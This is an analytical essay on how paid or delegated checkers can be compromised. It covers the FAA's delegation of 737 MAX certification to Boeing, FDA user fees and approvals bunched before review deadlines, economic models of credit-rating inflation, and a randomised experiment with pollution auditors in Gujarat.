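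Boeing had evidence against this assumption by 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator test and found the result "catastrophic". Another, helped by a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. An engineer then asked whether Boeing should raise the rating, since some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough, but Boeing kept the lower one. It recorded the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the employees acting for the FAA saw them. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said that no rule required it to. Two pilots are a very small sample, but one slow test pilot is enough to cast doubt on an argument that relies on pilots always reacting quickly.

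The simulator tests were also easier than the real emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with the other warnings a failed sensor would set off. It found that the pilots on the two fatal flights and the earlier flight to Jakarta did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times may have been wrong too. An international panel of regulators looked for studies that supported the FAA's figures and found none.

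Some commentators blamed the airlines and their pilots. Both Lion Air pilots had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours, although the Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on them. The crew on the flight to Jakarta recovered from a misfire, but only after a third pilot recognised what was happening.

After the crashes, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, to decide whether the MAX could fly again. In December 2020 the Republican majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

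### What the FAA knew about the redesign

On the morning of 30 March 2016, the two executives running the MAX programme approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA office responsible for pilot training to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. An official there agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign himself. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. Boeing's chief executive later said the company had wanted the manual to include only what was useful to pilots. Most MAX pilots did not learn that MCAS existed until after the Lion Air crash.

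FAA test pilots knew about the redesign from taking part in flights that used it, but they did not tell other offices. The office that oversaw Boeing and the training office learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing had not updated the certification plans that should have described the redesign.

Knowledge of MCAS was also incomplete inside Boeing. The chief project engineer, one of the two executives who approved the redesign, told the committee that he did not know at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond.

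The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted the first and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. Two months later, it certified the aircraft.

### The Boeing employees who signed for the FAA

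Congress allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Under the older arrangement it appointed individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. Under ODA the FAA authorises a company, and an experienced company can then choose which employees act for the FAA.

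Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, known during the MAX's certification as authorised representatives. They could inspect and test a design and find that it met the rules. The FAA was then supposed to review their work and issue the type certificate. They could also issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, a power that the FAA took back for the MAX in 2019 and has since partly restored.

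The representatives were supposed to put the FAA's interests first, but Boeing paid and supervised them. Boeing thus managed its own checkers, whereas a bank that disliked a bond rating had to find a more accommodating agency. The international panel also found that Boeing's procedures made it hard for representatives to speak directly to FAA engineers. The FAA had wanted this to some extent, because its experts were receiving too many questions. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had only 24 engineers, about one for every 60 representatives.

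An engineer who had worked under both arrangements told the *Seattle Times* that under the old one, people knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not make the decisions the FAA would make. He said this check had disappeared.

In December 2015 one representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which the software kept undoing the pilot's corrections, he raised concerns about repeated activation. Another engineer wrongly assured colleagues that MCAS would shut down if the sensor was faulty. A review meeting concluded that there was "no real requirement violation" and that MCAS did not need to be redesigned to deal with false readings. The representative did not tell the FAA, and no rule required him to.

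A survey suggests that others felt pressure from the company. In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing reported the results of an internal survey of its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. The 39% covers only those who answered, who may have been more or less troubled than the rest, though it is often quoted as if it covered all of Boeing's representatives. The committee says in one place that 39% had "experienced" undue pressure, a stronger claim than that they perceived it. The two senior managers of the MAX programme knew of the survey and told the committee they did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

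The FAA sometimes acted on such complaints. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement with Boeing over two cases, which both included allegations that the company had unduly pressured these employees or interfered with their work. The penalty was less than 1% of what Boeing stood to lose on the Southwest contract alone if the FAA had required simulator training.

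### How much did Boeing certify?

The *New York Times* reported in July 2019, citing an unnamed FAA official, that Boeing certified 96% of its own work in 2018. Critics often repeat this figure, but it should not be applied to the MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017.

According to a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020), which the House committee cites, the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91, or 87%, by November 2016. These plans set out how a manufacturer will show that it meets the rules. The same office reported that four American manufacturers together approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, so Boeing was not unusual in approving most of its own work. However, the international panel did think it unusual that the FAA had let Boeing accept certification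 plans.

These percentages don't show how important the delegated work was. The FAA meant ODA to cover well-understood, low-risk designs so that its own engineers could focus on what was new or critical to safety. It could have delegated 90% of the work without much danger if it had kept MCAS in the 10% it reviewed itself.

### Where the official inquiries disagreed

Four official inquiries examined the approval. They largely agree on the facts but differ over what those facts say about delegation.

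| Inquiry | Who ran it | Main finding | View of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | An international panel that the FAA commissioned | FAA staff received fragmented information and did not fully understand MCAS | The FAA should be more directly involved where safety is critical |
| Special Committee, January 2020 | Experts appointed by the transportation secretary | The certification system was effective, but nobody had to assess the risk of the whole aircraft | Keep it and improve it |
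| House committee, September 2020 | Democratic staff | Boeing withheld important information and the FAA failed to oversee it | Excessive, and riddled with conflicts of interest |
| Department of Transportation OIG, February 2021 | The department's inspector general | Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, but the FAA significantly misunderstood MCAS | Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that its representatives were independent enough |

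Boeing and the FAA mostly followed the certification process, but two committees drew opposite conclusions from this. The Special Committee took it as evidence that the system was sound and needed only improvement. It also concluded that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. The House committee argued that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules must be flawed. The House committee's argument is more convincing. After the Lion Air crash, an unfinished FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no breach of the rules, so the rules evidently did not require Boeing to disclose some of the most important facts.

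The inspector general's report is the most useful of the four on how this happened. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports its finding that the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes to the aircraft were significant. The FAA could not easily focus on the riskiest parts of the design if Boeing decided which parts those were. Dowling (2021), in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*, quotes a passage about Boeing engineers who approved designs they had worked on. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them.

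The House report came from one party's staff and uses stronger language than the others, including a charge of regulatory capture. But its main criticisms have support outside that party. The inspector general and the international panel reached similar conclusions about the FAA's understanding of MCAS, and the Senate's Republican staff also severely criticized both Boeing and the FAA.

It is less clear that delegation caused the failure. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign and raised no alarm, while a Boeing representative asked about the fatal weakness more than a year before certification. If the FAA had done more of the work itself, its own reviewer might have missed the problem that the representative saw. But the representative had no duty to report his concerns to the FAA and no easy way to do so.

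### Judging the builders instead of the aircraft

The sociologist John Downer offered a more general defence of delegation in *Trust and Technology* (2010), well before the MAX crashes. He argued that aviation regulators cannot fully judge an aircraft and so have to judge the people who build it. Deciding which tests to run, and whether they resemble real flight closely enough, requires a feel for the design that engineers gain mainly by working on it, and the regulator's staff mostly lack it. The regulator therefore leaves many technical questions to the manufacturer's engineers and considers whether those engineers deserve its trust. On this view, extensive delegation is not in itself a sign of capture, and hiring more FAA engineers would not remove the need for it.

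Flight testing cannot show that an airliner is as reliable as it is expected to be. The usual target for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is less than one in a billion flight hours, and a hundred aircraft flying day and night would take more than a thousand years to fly that long. A regulator who wants that much assurance has to rely on engineers' judgement, much as Hardwig's layperson relies on an expert whose evidence she cannot follow.

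The industry's safety record gives this argument some support. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines operated about 90 million flights with one passenger death, while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work.

But the record is weaker evidence about certification than it appears. It also reflects the quality of pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, and many of those flights were on older models whose faults had emerged over years of service. It leaves out both MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines. New designs did less well, and regulators grounded two Boeing models developed under ODA, the MAX and the 787 Dreamliner, whose batteries caught fire in 2013. The House committee does not blame ODA for everything that went wrong with them, but it thinks the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

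An outsider could have understood the flaw in MCAS. A Boeing engineer had described it in a one-sentence email, and the tanker already had a remedy. The international panel believed that if FAA staff had fully understood the software, they would probably have asked for an issue paper on it. The panel thought this paper would have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots normally use to raise and lower the nose. Downer's argument explains why a regulator will miss some faults, but the FAA could have found this one.

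His argument also justifies delegation only if the regulator judges the people it relies on, and ODA made that harder. The inspector general warned in 2011 that ODA had "significantly reduced" the FAA's role in approving the people who acted on its behalf. Boeing chose most of them, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's engineers. The FAA had given up much of its direct knowledge of the aircraft, and it also knew less than before about the people whose judgement it relied on instead.

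## Did industry money and deadlines weaken drug safety review?

The FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States, uses its own scientists to review drugs. But drug makers now pay for most of this work, and in return the FDA has promised to meet deadlines it negotiates with them.

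### How the FDA reviews a drug

A company that wants to sell a new drug must show that the drug is safe and effective, and the company designs and pays for the trials itself. Early trials use small groups to identify side effects and a suitable dose. Later ones compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. The company then sends the FDA its results, including data on individual patients. The FDA's doctors and statisticians reanalyse the data, and its inspectors visit factories and trial sites. In difficult cases the agency may consult a committee of outside advisers, but it does not have to follow their advice. It then either approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing the problems that prevent approval. Many companies fix these problems and apply again.

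FDA reviewers see more of the evidence on a drug than the FAA's engineers saw on MCAS, but they still depend on the company's trials. They can catch a mistake in the analysis, but not a danger that the trials were too small or short to reveal. If a drug kills one user in 10,000, trials in which 3,000 people take it have only about a 26% chance of including even one such death.

### What the industry pays for

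By the early 1990s, drug makers and patients' groups, especially AIDS activists, were complaining that the FDA took too long to review drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA would aim to decide 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments. The 1997 renewal cut the standard deadline to ten months.

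Reviews did get faster. They averaged more than 29 months in 1992, according to *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees. The letter puts the median today at 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority drugs. Those medians match the current deadlines exactly once you add the 60 days between a company's application and the start of the clock for most new drugs.

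Industry fees covered 77% of the cost of drug review in the 2025 financial year ($1.36 billion of $1.76 billion), according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. In 2008 they covered about half. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* set the fee for an application with clinical data at $4.68 million, but most of the money comes from annual fees on drugs already on the market.

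This arrangement gives a single company much less power than issuer-pays gave a bank. The fee is the same whether the FDA approves the drug or rejects it, and a rejected company cannot take its application to a rival American regulator. The industry as a whole has more influence, because the FDA's authority to collect fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* explains. If Congress then failed to pass the renewal, the FDA would lose about three quarters of its drug review budget.

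The current law expires in September 2027. In *BIO 2026* (2026), Orelli reports that the FDA and the industry held 127 negotiating sessions to agree on its replacement. Patients and consumers had far fewer. The log in the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 sessions with industry up to 8 January 2026 and three with other groups up to 9 January. According to the FDA's minutes (2026), the seventh meeting with patient and consumer groups was a half-hour call in May to confirm that the negotiations had ended. At the previous meeting, according to the FDA's April minutes (2026), consumer groups had raised concerns about public health outcomes and asked for independent researchers to have access to data.

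The FDA published the proposed agreement in August 2026. It keeps the same deadlines for reviewing new drugs, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a new option to extend a deadline once, by three months, to resolve problems at a factory. The FDA would also hire an outside body to study first-round reviews. The study would aim to reduce avoidable rejections, missed deadlines and extensions, but not mistaken approvals.

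The FDA must send the user fee renewal package to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) by the law firm Akin Gump. In November 2026 a senior FDA official said the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

### Approvals just before the deadline

No law requires the FDA to meet its deadlines, but missing them could put the fees at risk. An approval that comes a day late counts as a miss just as much as one that comes a year late. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) points out that this gives the agency a strong reason to finish just before the deadline and much less reason to hurry after it. Approvals should therefore bunch in the last weeks before the deadline.

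FDA drug approvals cluster around review deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), examined 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that it had not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before 1992 there was no such peak. Approvals of standard drugs peaked in month 12 under the original deadline and in month 10 after the deadline changed in 1997. The fall after month 10 was small enough to be chance, but the peak's shift with the deadline is hard to explain unless the deadline caused the peak.

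Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, had already worked with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn to study whether these last-minute approvals were less safe. Their *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at any other time under the fee law. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the last-minute approvals. The odds of a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, were 4.4 times as high. Because both problems are rare, the last-minute approvals had them roughly that many times as often. The estimates were very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 20.5 for warnings.

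The comparison group includes both drugs that the FDA approved early, perhaps because they were plainly good, and drugs that it first sent back and approved only after another round of review. If the drugs it sent back were safer, that might be more because a second review helps than because a rushed first review does harm. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues partly address this problem, since they found that last-minute approvals had different safety records from both very early approvals and late ones.

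FDA officials objected to Carpenter's data. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency could not reproduce the figures, and Douglas Throckmorton, one of its deputy directors, said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline. Carpenter's data put only 28% of drugs in that group. The two sides may have used different deadlines, since the FDA sets a new one when a company resubmits an application, while Carpenter's team counted from the first submission.

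That July, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study, printed letters from both sides. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted some mistakes, including leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. He released his data and a 151-page memorandum. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved just before deadlines were later withdrawn or received a black-box warning, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the corrections reduced the ratio from nearly five to three.

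These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At the second group's rate, about four of the last-minute approvals would have had problems, so the finding depends on roughly nine additional drugs. A few disputed classifications could change it considerably.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and found a similar pattern. Last-minute approvals had 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a black-box warning. The standard errors imply plausible ranges of about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings. Carpenter and his new co-authors controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status, the company's experience and the year. They also matched last-minute approvals with similar drugs approved at other times. But their main model did not include how many people took each drug, and rare harms are easier to discover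 in widely used drugs.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage happens in the final stage of review, when the FDA consults its advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff said that deadlines could make them rush the label. The FDA was also less likely to take a drug to an advisory committee once it had deadlines to meet. This decline may have been larger for last-minute approvals, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions and probably made some of those decisions worse, but the size of that effect is much less certain.

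### Was it the deadline or the money?

The FDA reviewed every drug in Carpenter's safety comparisons under the fee law, so the comparisons would not have detected whether industry money had made the agency equally more lenient towards all drugs. They are evidence about deadlines, which Congress could also impose on an FDA funded entirely by taxes. But the money mattered at least indirectly, because paying for the review gave the industry a place in the negotiations that set the deadlines.

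Other researchers have compared drugs from before and after 1992 to estimate the combined effect of fees, extra staff and deadlines. Ernst Berndt and colleagues, in *Industry Funding of the FDA* (2005), found that the law made approvals faster and that the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons did not change significantly. This is good evidence against the claim that user fees made new drugs much more dangerous overall. It does not contradict Carpenter's results, since extra staff may have improved most reviews while the deadlines harmed a few. Withdrawals are also so rare that the comparison could easily miss a moderate change.

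Slow review also harms patients, who go without drugs that would have helped them. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Berndt and colleagues tried to weigh the benefits of faster review against the harm from unsafe drugs. They estimated that the fee laws brought consumers and producers combined gains of $14 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each. They also estimated that drugs reviewed under the fee laws and later withdrawn caused a loss of at most 56,000 life-years.

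On these figures, the bargain was well worth making. But Philipson and colleagues inferred the benefits from what people spent on drugs, not from how long patients lived, and they counted harm only from withdrawn drugs, leaving out those that stayed on sale with a new warning. They also assessed the package as a whole, not the deadlines alone. If most of the time saved came from having more reviewers, the FDA could have kept most of the benefit with a less rigid deadline. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

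### Vioxx

The best-known of the last-minute approvals was Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that the FDA approved in May 1999, just inside the six-month deadline. Vioxx was meant to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers, and Merck tested this by comparing it with one of them, naproxen, in a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis.

By March 2000, Merck had the results of a trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of them had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The published paper left out three heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. Merck said these had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis, but the journal's editors later issued an expression of concern.

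The FDA's advisers discussed the trial in February 2001, but the Vioxx label did not mention the heart findings until April 2002, two years after Merck learned of them. The FDA had no power to order a new label, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck. Its strongest option was to take the drug off the market, which was hard to justify while the evidence was in dispute. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

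David Graham, a scientist in the FDA office that monitored drugs after approval, studied the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan and found a higher risk of heart disease among patients taking Vioxx, especially at high doses. In November 2004 he told the Senate Finance Committee that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions. He estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. FDA managers disputed his account, and the estimate depends on applying risks from a few trials to millions of users. Graham also criticised the FDA for letting the office that had approved a drug decide what to do if it later proved dangerous, because that office had to admit its own mistake before it could act.

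Vioxx is a weak example of harm from a deadline. The trial that revealed the heart risk finished ten months after the approval, so another few weeks of review would not have helped. The user-fee law may have contributed in another way, because until 2002 the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing drugs before approval and not on monitoring them afterwards. The money strengthened review, and monitoring fell behind.

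### Aduhelm

The FDA knew about the main weakness in the evidence for Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, before it approved the drug. The manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. When more data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial, with the same design, still showed no benefit.

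In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked. Ten of the 11 advisers said no, and the other was uncertain. The FDA's statisticians also opposed approval. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway through accelerated approval, a route it had not asked the committee to consider. Accelerated approval lets the FDA accept an indirect sign of benefit in a serious disease. For Aduhelm, that sign was a reduction in amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Scientists disagreed about whether removing amyloid helps patients. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

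In December 2022, the staff of two House committees published the results of their investigation in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, and found that the agency had not properly recorded all of its contacts. FDA officials had also written the briefing document for the advisory committee jointly with the company. The staff called the approval process "rife with irregularities". Biogen initially priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year, but Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, would pay for it only in clinical trials. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug.

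The FDA approved Aduhelm on the day of its deadline, but it had already extended that deadline by three months and had been discussing the data with Biogen for about two years, so a shortage of time does not explain the decision. The investigators documented that the FDA helped present Biogen's case to the advisers who were supposed to question it. They did not show that user fees influenced the decision, and patients' groups had also campaigned for approval.

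### Advisers with ties to industry

Those advisers are often researchers who have also worked for drug companies. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, studied 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one adviser or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the outcome at any meeting.

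The kind of industry tie seems to matter. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 advisers over 15 years. Advisers with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the usual odds of voting in its favour. For those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were about five times the usual level. But advisers who also had ties to its competitors showed no such preference. A ban on all industry ties would therefore exclude many experts who show no sign of bias. Some advisers may also have worked with a company because they already believed in its drug.

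Disclosure rules also miss later payments. Charles Piller reported in *Hidden Conflicts?* (2018) that 40 of 107 doctors who had advised the FDA later received more than $10,000 from the makers of drugs they had voted on or from competitors. These payments do not prove that anyone voted in the hope of a reward, but a rule that covers only past and present ties cannot address that possibility.

### New powers after approval

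After Vioxx, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which removed the weakness that had delayed the warning. The FDA can now order a company to change a label, run a safety study after approval or restrict how doctors prescribe a drug, and it can fine companies that refuse. The law also limited the number of advisers with financial conflicts and told the FDA to build a system, now called Sentinel, that searches insurance and medical records for signs of harm. It let the agency spend more of the fee money on safety monitoring. But it also renewed the user fees, and the review deadlines remained in place.

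The law also required companies and researchers to register most trials publicly and post the results, usually within a year of finishing. This makes it harder to hide an unfavourable trial, but compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that of 4,209 trials due to report results, only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The FDA could seek fines of more than $10,000 a day, but it did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021.

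Safety studies after approval have a mixed record too. In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017), Steven Woloshin and colleagues looked at 614 studies that the FDA had requested in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed just over half of them and had not started one in five. In December 2022, after Aduhelm, Congress addressed part of this problem by allowing the FDA to require that a trial to confirm a drug's benefit be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

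More recently the FDA has lost staff while promising to work faster. In March 2025 the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said drug reviewers would keep theirs. The FDA had planned to add four reviewers at its main drug centre under that year's adjustment for extra workload, but it had hired only one by September. The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 sets aside money to restore staffing to its 2025 level, according to Akin Gump, but cuts base fee revenue by $48.3 million.

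In June 2025 the FDA also announced a voucher scheme for drugs that serve what it calls national priorities. The agency aims to review these drugs in one to two months, when even its priority reviews normally take six months or more. It says it will do this by having its experts decide as a team and having companies submit much of the application early. If the 2003 survey is a guide, the stages most at risk are the consultation with outside advisers and the wording of the label.

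## Does it matter who chooses and pays the checker?

A bank that disliked a bond rating could try another agency, but drug companies dealing with the FDA don't have that choice. Two simple models show how being able to choose the checker can make verdicts too favorable, one in which a checker is willing to lie and one in which every checker is honest.

### When does lying pay?

Suppose a checker has found a fault in a client's product and must decide whether to report it. Let *L* be the fees the checker expects to lose by reporting the fault. Let *q* be the chance that outsiders will catch a checker that keeps quiet, and *R* the value of its reputation, meaning the future profits it would then lose. The checker gains by hiding the fault if

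*L* > *q* × *R*.

Suppose an agency's reputation is worth $50 million and one client's future fees are worth $2 million. If a bad verdict has a 50% chance of driving that client away, the agency's expected loss from reporting a fault, *L*, is $1 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, hiding the fault costs $2.5 million on average, so the agency does better by reporting it. If the chance of exposure is only 1%, the average cost of hiding it falls to $500,000, which is less than *L*, so the agency profits from lying. With a client worth ten times as much, lying is profitable unless the chance of exposure is at least 20%.

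In Cole and Cooley's model, an agency was equally honest whether issuers or investors paid the fee. Here the arrangement matters, because a client can punish a particular verdict by leaving. If a regulator assigned the agency to the client and paid it a fixed fee, *L* would be zero, and even a small risk of exposure would make honesty more profitable than dishonesty.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) develops this idea into a full model of the rating business. An agency sets its fee, examines a bond and shows the issuer the rating. The issuer then decides whether to buy the rating and publish it. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by offering a good one. Some investors understand this, but others take ratings at face value. These trusting investors might include pension fund managers whose pay depends little on how their bonds perform.

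A good rating is worth more to an issuer when there are more trusting investors to sell to, so the agency can charge more for it. An inflated rating can hurt the agency's reputation only if the bond defaults. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect agencies to inflate ratings more in a boom, when investors do less checking of their own and defaults are rare. More accurate rating methods do not necessarily reduce inflated ratings. They increase the temptation to inflate by making a good rating more valuable to trusting investors, but they also make it more likely that a bond the agency privately thought was bad will default and expose the agency.

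In their model, Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default, which they admit is somewhat extreme. An agency can usually blame its rating model or bad luck, so the chance of being caught is probably lower than they assume and the temptation to lie greater. But investors were not entirely naive. Griffin and colleagues cite work by He, Qian and Strahan, who found that the largest issuers of mortgage securities had to pay investors more interest despite their better ratings.

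### How honest checkers can mislead

Now suppose that no checker lies. Each checker's estimate of a product's quality is the true quality plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The client asks two checkers and publishes the higher estimate.

The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The average of the two estimates is correct in the long run, so the bias is half the typical gap. For errors of this kind the mean gap is 2*s* ÷ √π, or about 1.13*s*, which makes the bias about 0.56*s*. If the client asks three checkers and publishes the best of the three opinions, the bias rises to about 0.85*s*. For a product that deserves a score of 70, the average published scores would be:

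| Checkers asked | Score if *s* is 5 | Score if *s* is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Two | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| Three | 74.2 | 78.5 |

The bias grows in proportion to the size of the errors. In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this kind of reasoning to explain why ratings became badly inflated only decades after issuers began paying for them in the 1970s. They argued that the products had become more complex. Agencies mostly agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking around. On a complicated product, agencies make larger errors and disagree more often, so an issuer gains more by shopping around, even if the agencies are as honest as before.

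Shopping for a favorable opinion achieves less when checkers share data and methods, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, publishing the better of two opinions creates a bias of 0.28*s*, half what it would be if the errors were independent. But the second opinion then also adds little information.

The two models call for different remedies. If clients are shopping among honest checkers, it is enough to make them publish every opinion they obtain, or at least say how many they asked for, so that investors can allow for the bias. Disclosure would not stop a checker from inflating its verdict to keep a client. Making the client pay in advance, whatever the verdict, removes the checker's immediate reason to inflate but still lets the client hide a bad result. Bolton and colleagues argue for requiring both disclosure and advance payment. They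 add that someone would have to oversee the agencies' methods, since an agency that has already collected its fee may not bother to do the work.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

These ideas are hard to test on rating agencies because nobody assigns agencies to bonds at random. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that did assign environmental auditors at random, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

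Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm could examine the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing an inaccurate report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

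The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew this could happen but not when.
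- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest got 40,000 or 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors, which showed how honest ordinary audits were.

The ordinary auditors often reported false readings. For airborne particles, they put 93% of the plants within the legal limit, and 73% in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat readings, 59% of the plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The bunching just below the limit suggests that many auditors made up numbers that would not attract attention.

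Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms were much more likely to report a violation at a plant they had been assigned to than at one that had hired them. The drop was therefore not caused by better auditors replacing worse ones.

About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

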